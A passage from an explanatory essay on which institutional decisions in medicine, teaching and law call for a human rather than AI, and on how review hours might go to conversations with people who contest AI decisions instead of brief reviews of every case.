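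Lovén expects the opposite pressure, that institutions which delegate too much will lose their authority without noticing. One measure Lovén proposes is to offer a human-only track and count how many people choose it. A court or clinic could do that cheaply if the human track weren't much slower.

In medicine, these reasons cover telling someone that they are dying, agreeing with a family to stop treatment, and therapy for people who want another person to listen, but not reading a scan or renewing a blood pressure drug. In teaching, they cover looking after pupils and decisions such as expulsion, where a child should be able to plead with a person, but not marking a vocabulary test. In law, they are strongest for sentencing, custody and contested hearings, and for advising a frightened client whether to plead guilty. They barely apply to finding precedents, because hardly anyone would feel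 wronged if software did it.

People's ability to contest a decision is a separate reason for human review, and it applies more widely. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a right to contest AI decisions, with procedures that depend on the stakes. The person who hears the challenge needs the power to change the result, but doesn't need to have made the original decision.

That lets a service use its review hours differently. Giving each of 100,000 decisions a two-minute review takes about 3,300 hours a year. In the same time, reviewers could hold a one-hour conversation with each of the 3,300 people who objected most, or 3.3% of the total. The MRI patient would do far better with that conversation than with a two-minute review. But this works only for people who know they have been wronged and have the energy to object, and Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal. A service could reduce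 the problem by telling people in plain words what the AI relied on and asking if anything is missing, as the American Arbitration Association does with its summaries. For refusals of care, where many of those affected are ill, there is still a good case for having a doctor read the file first.
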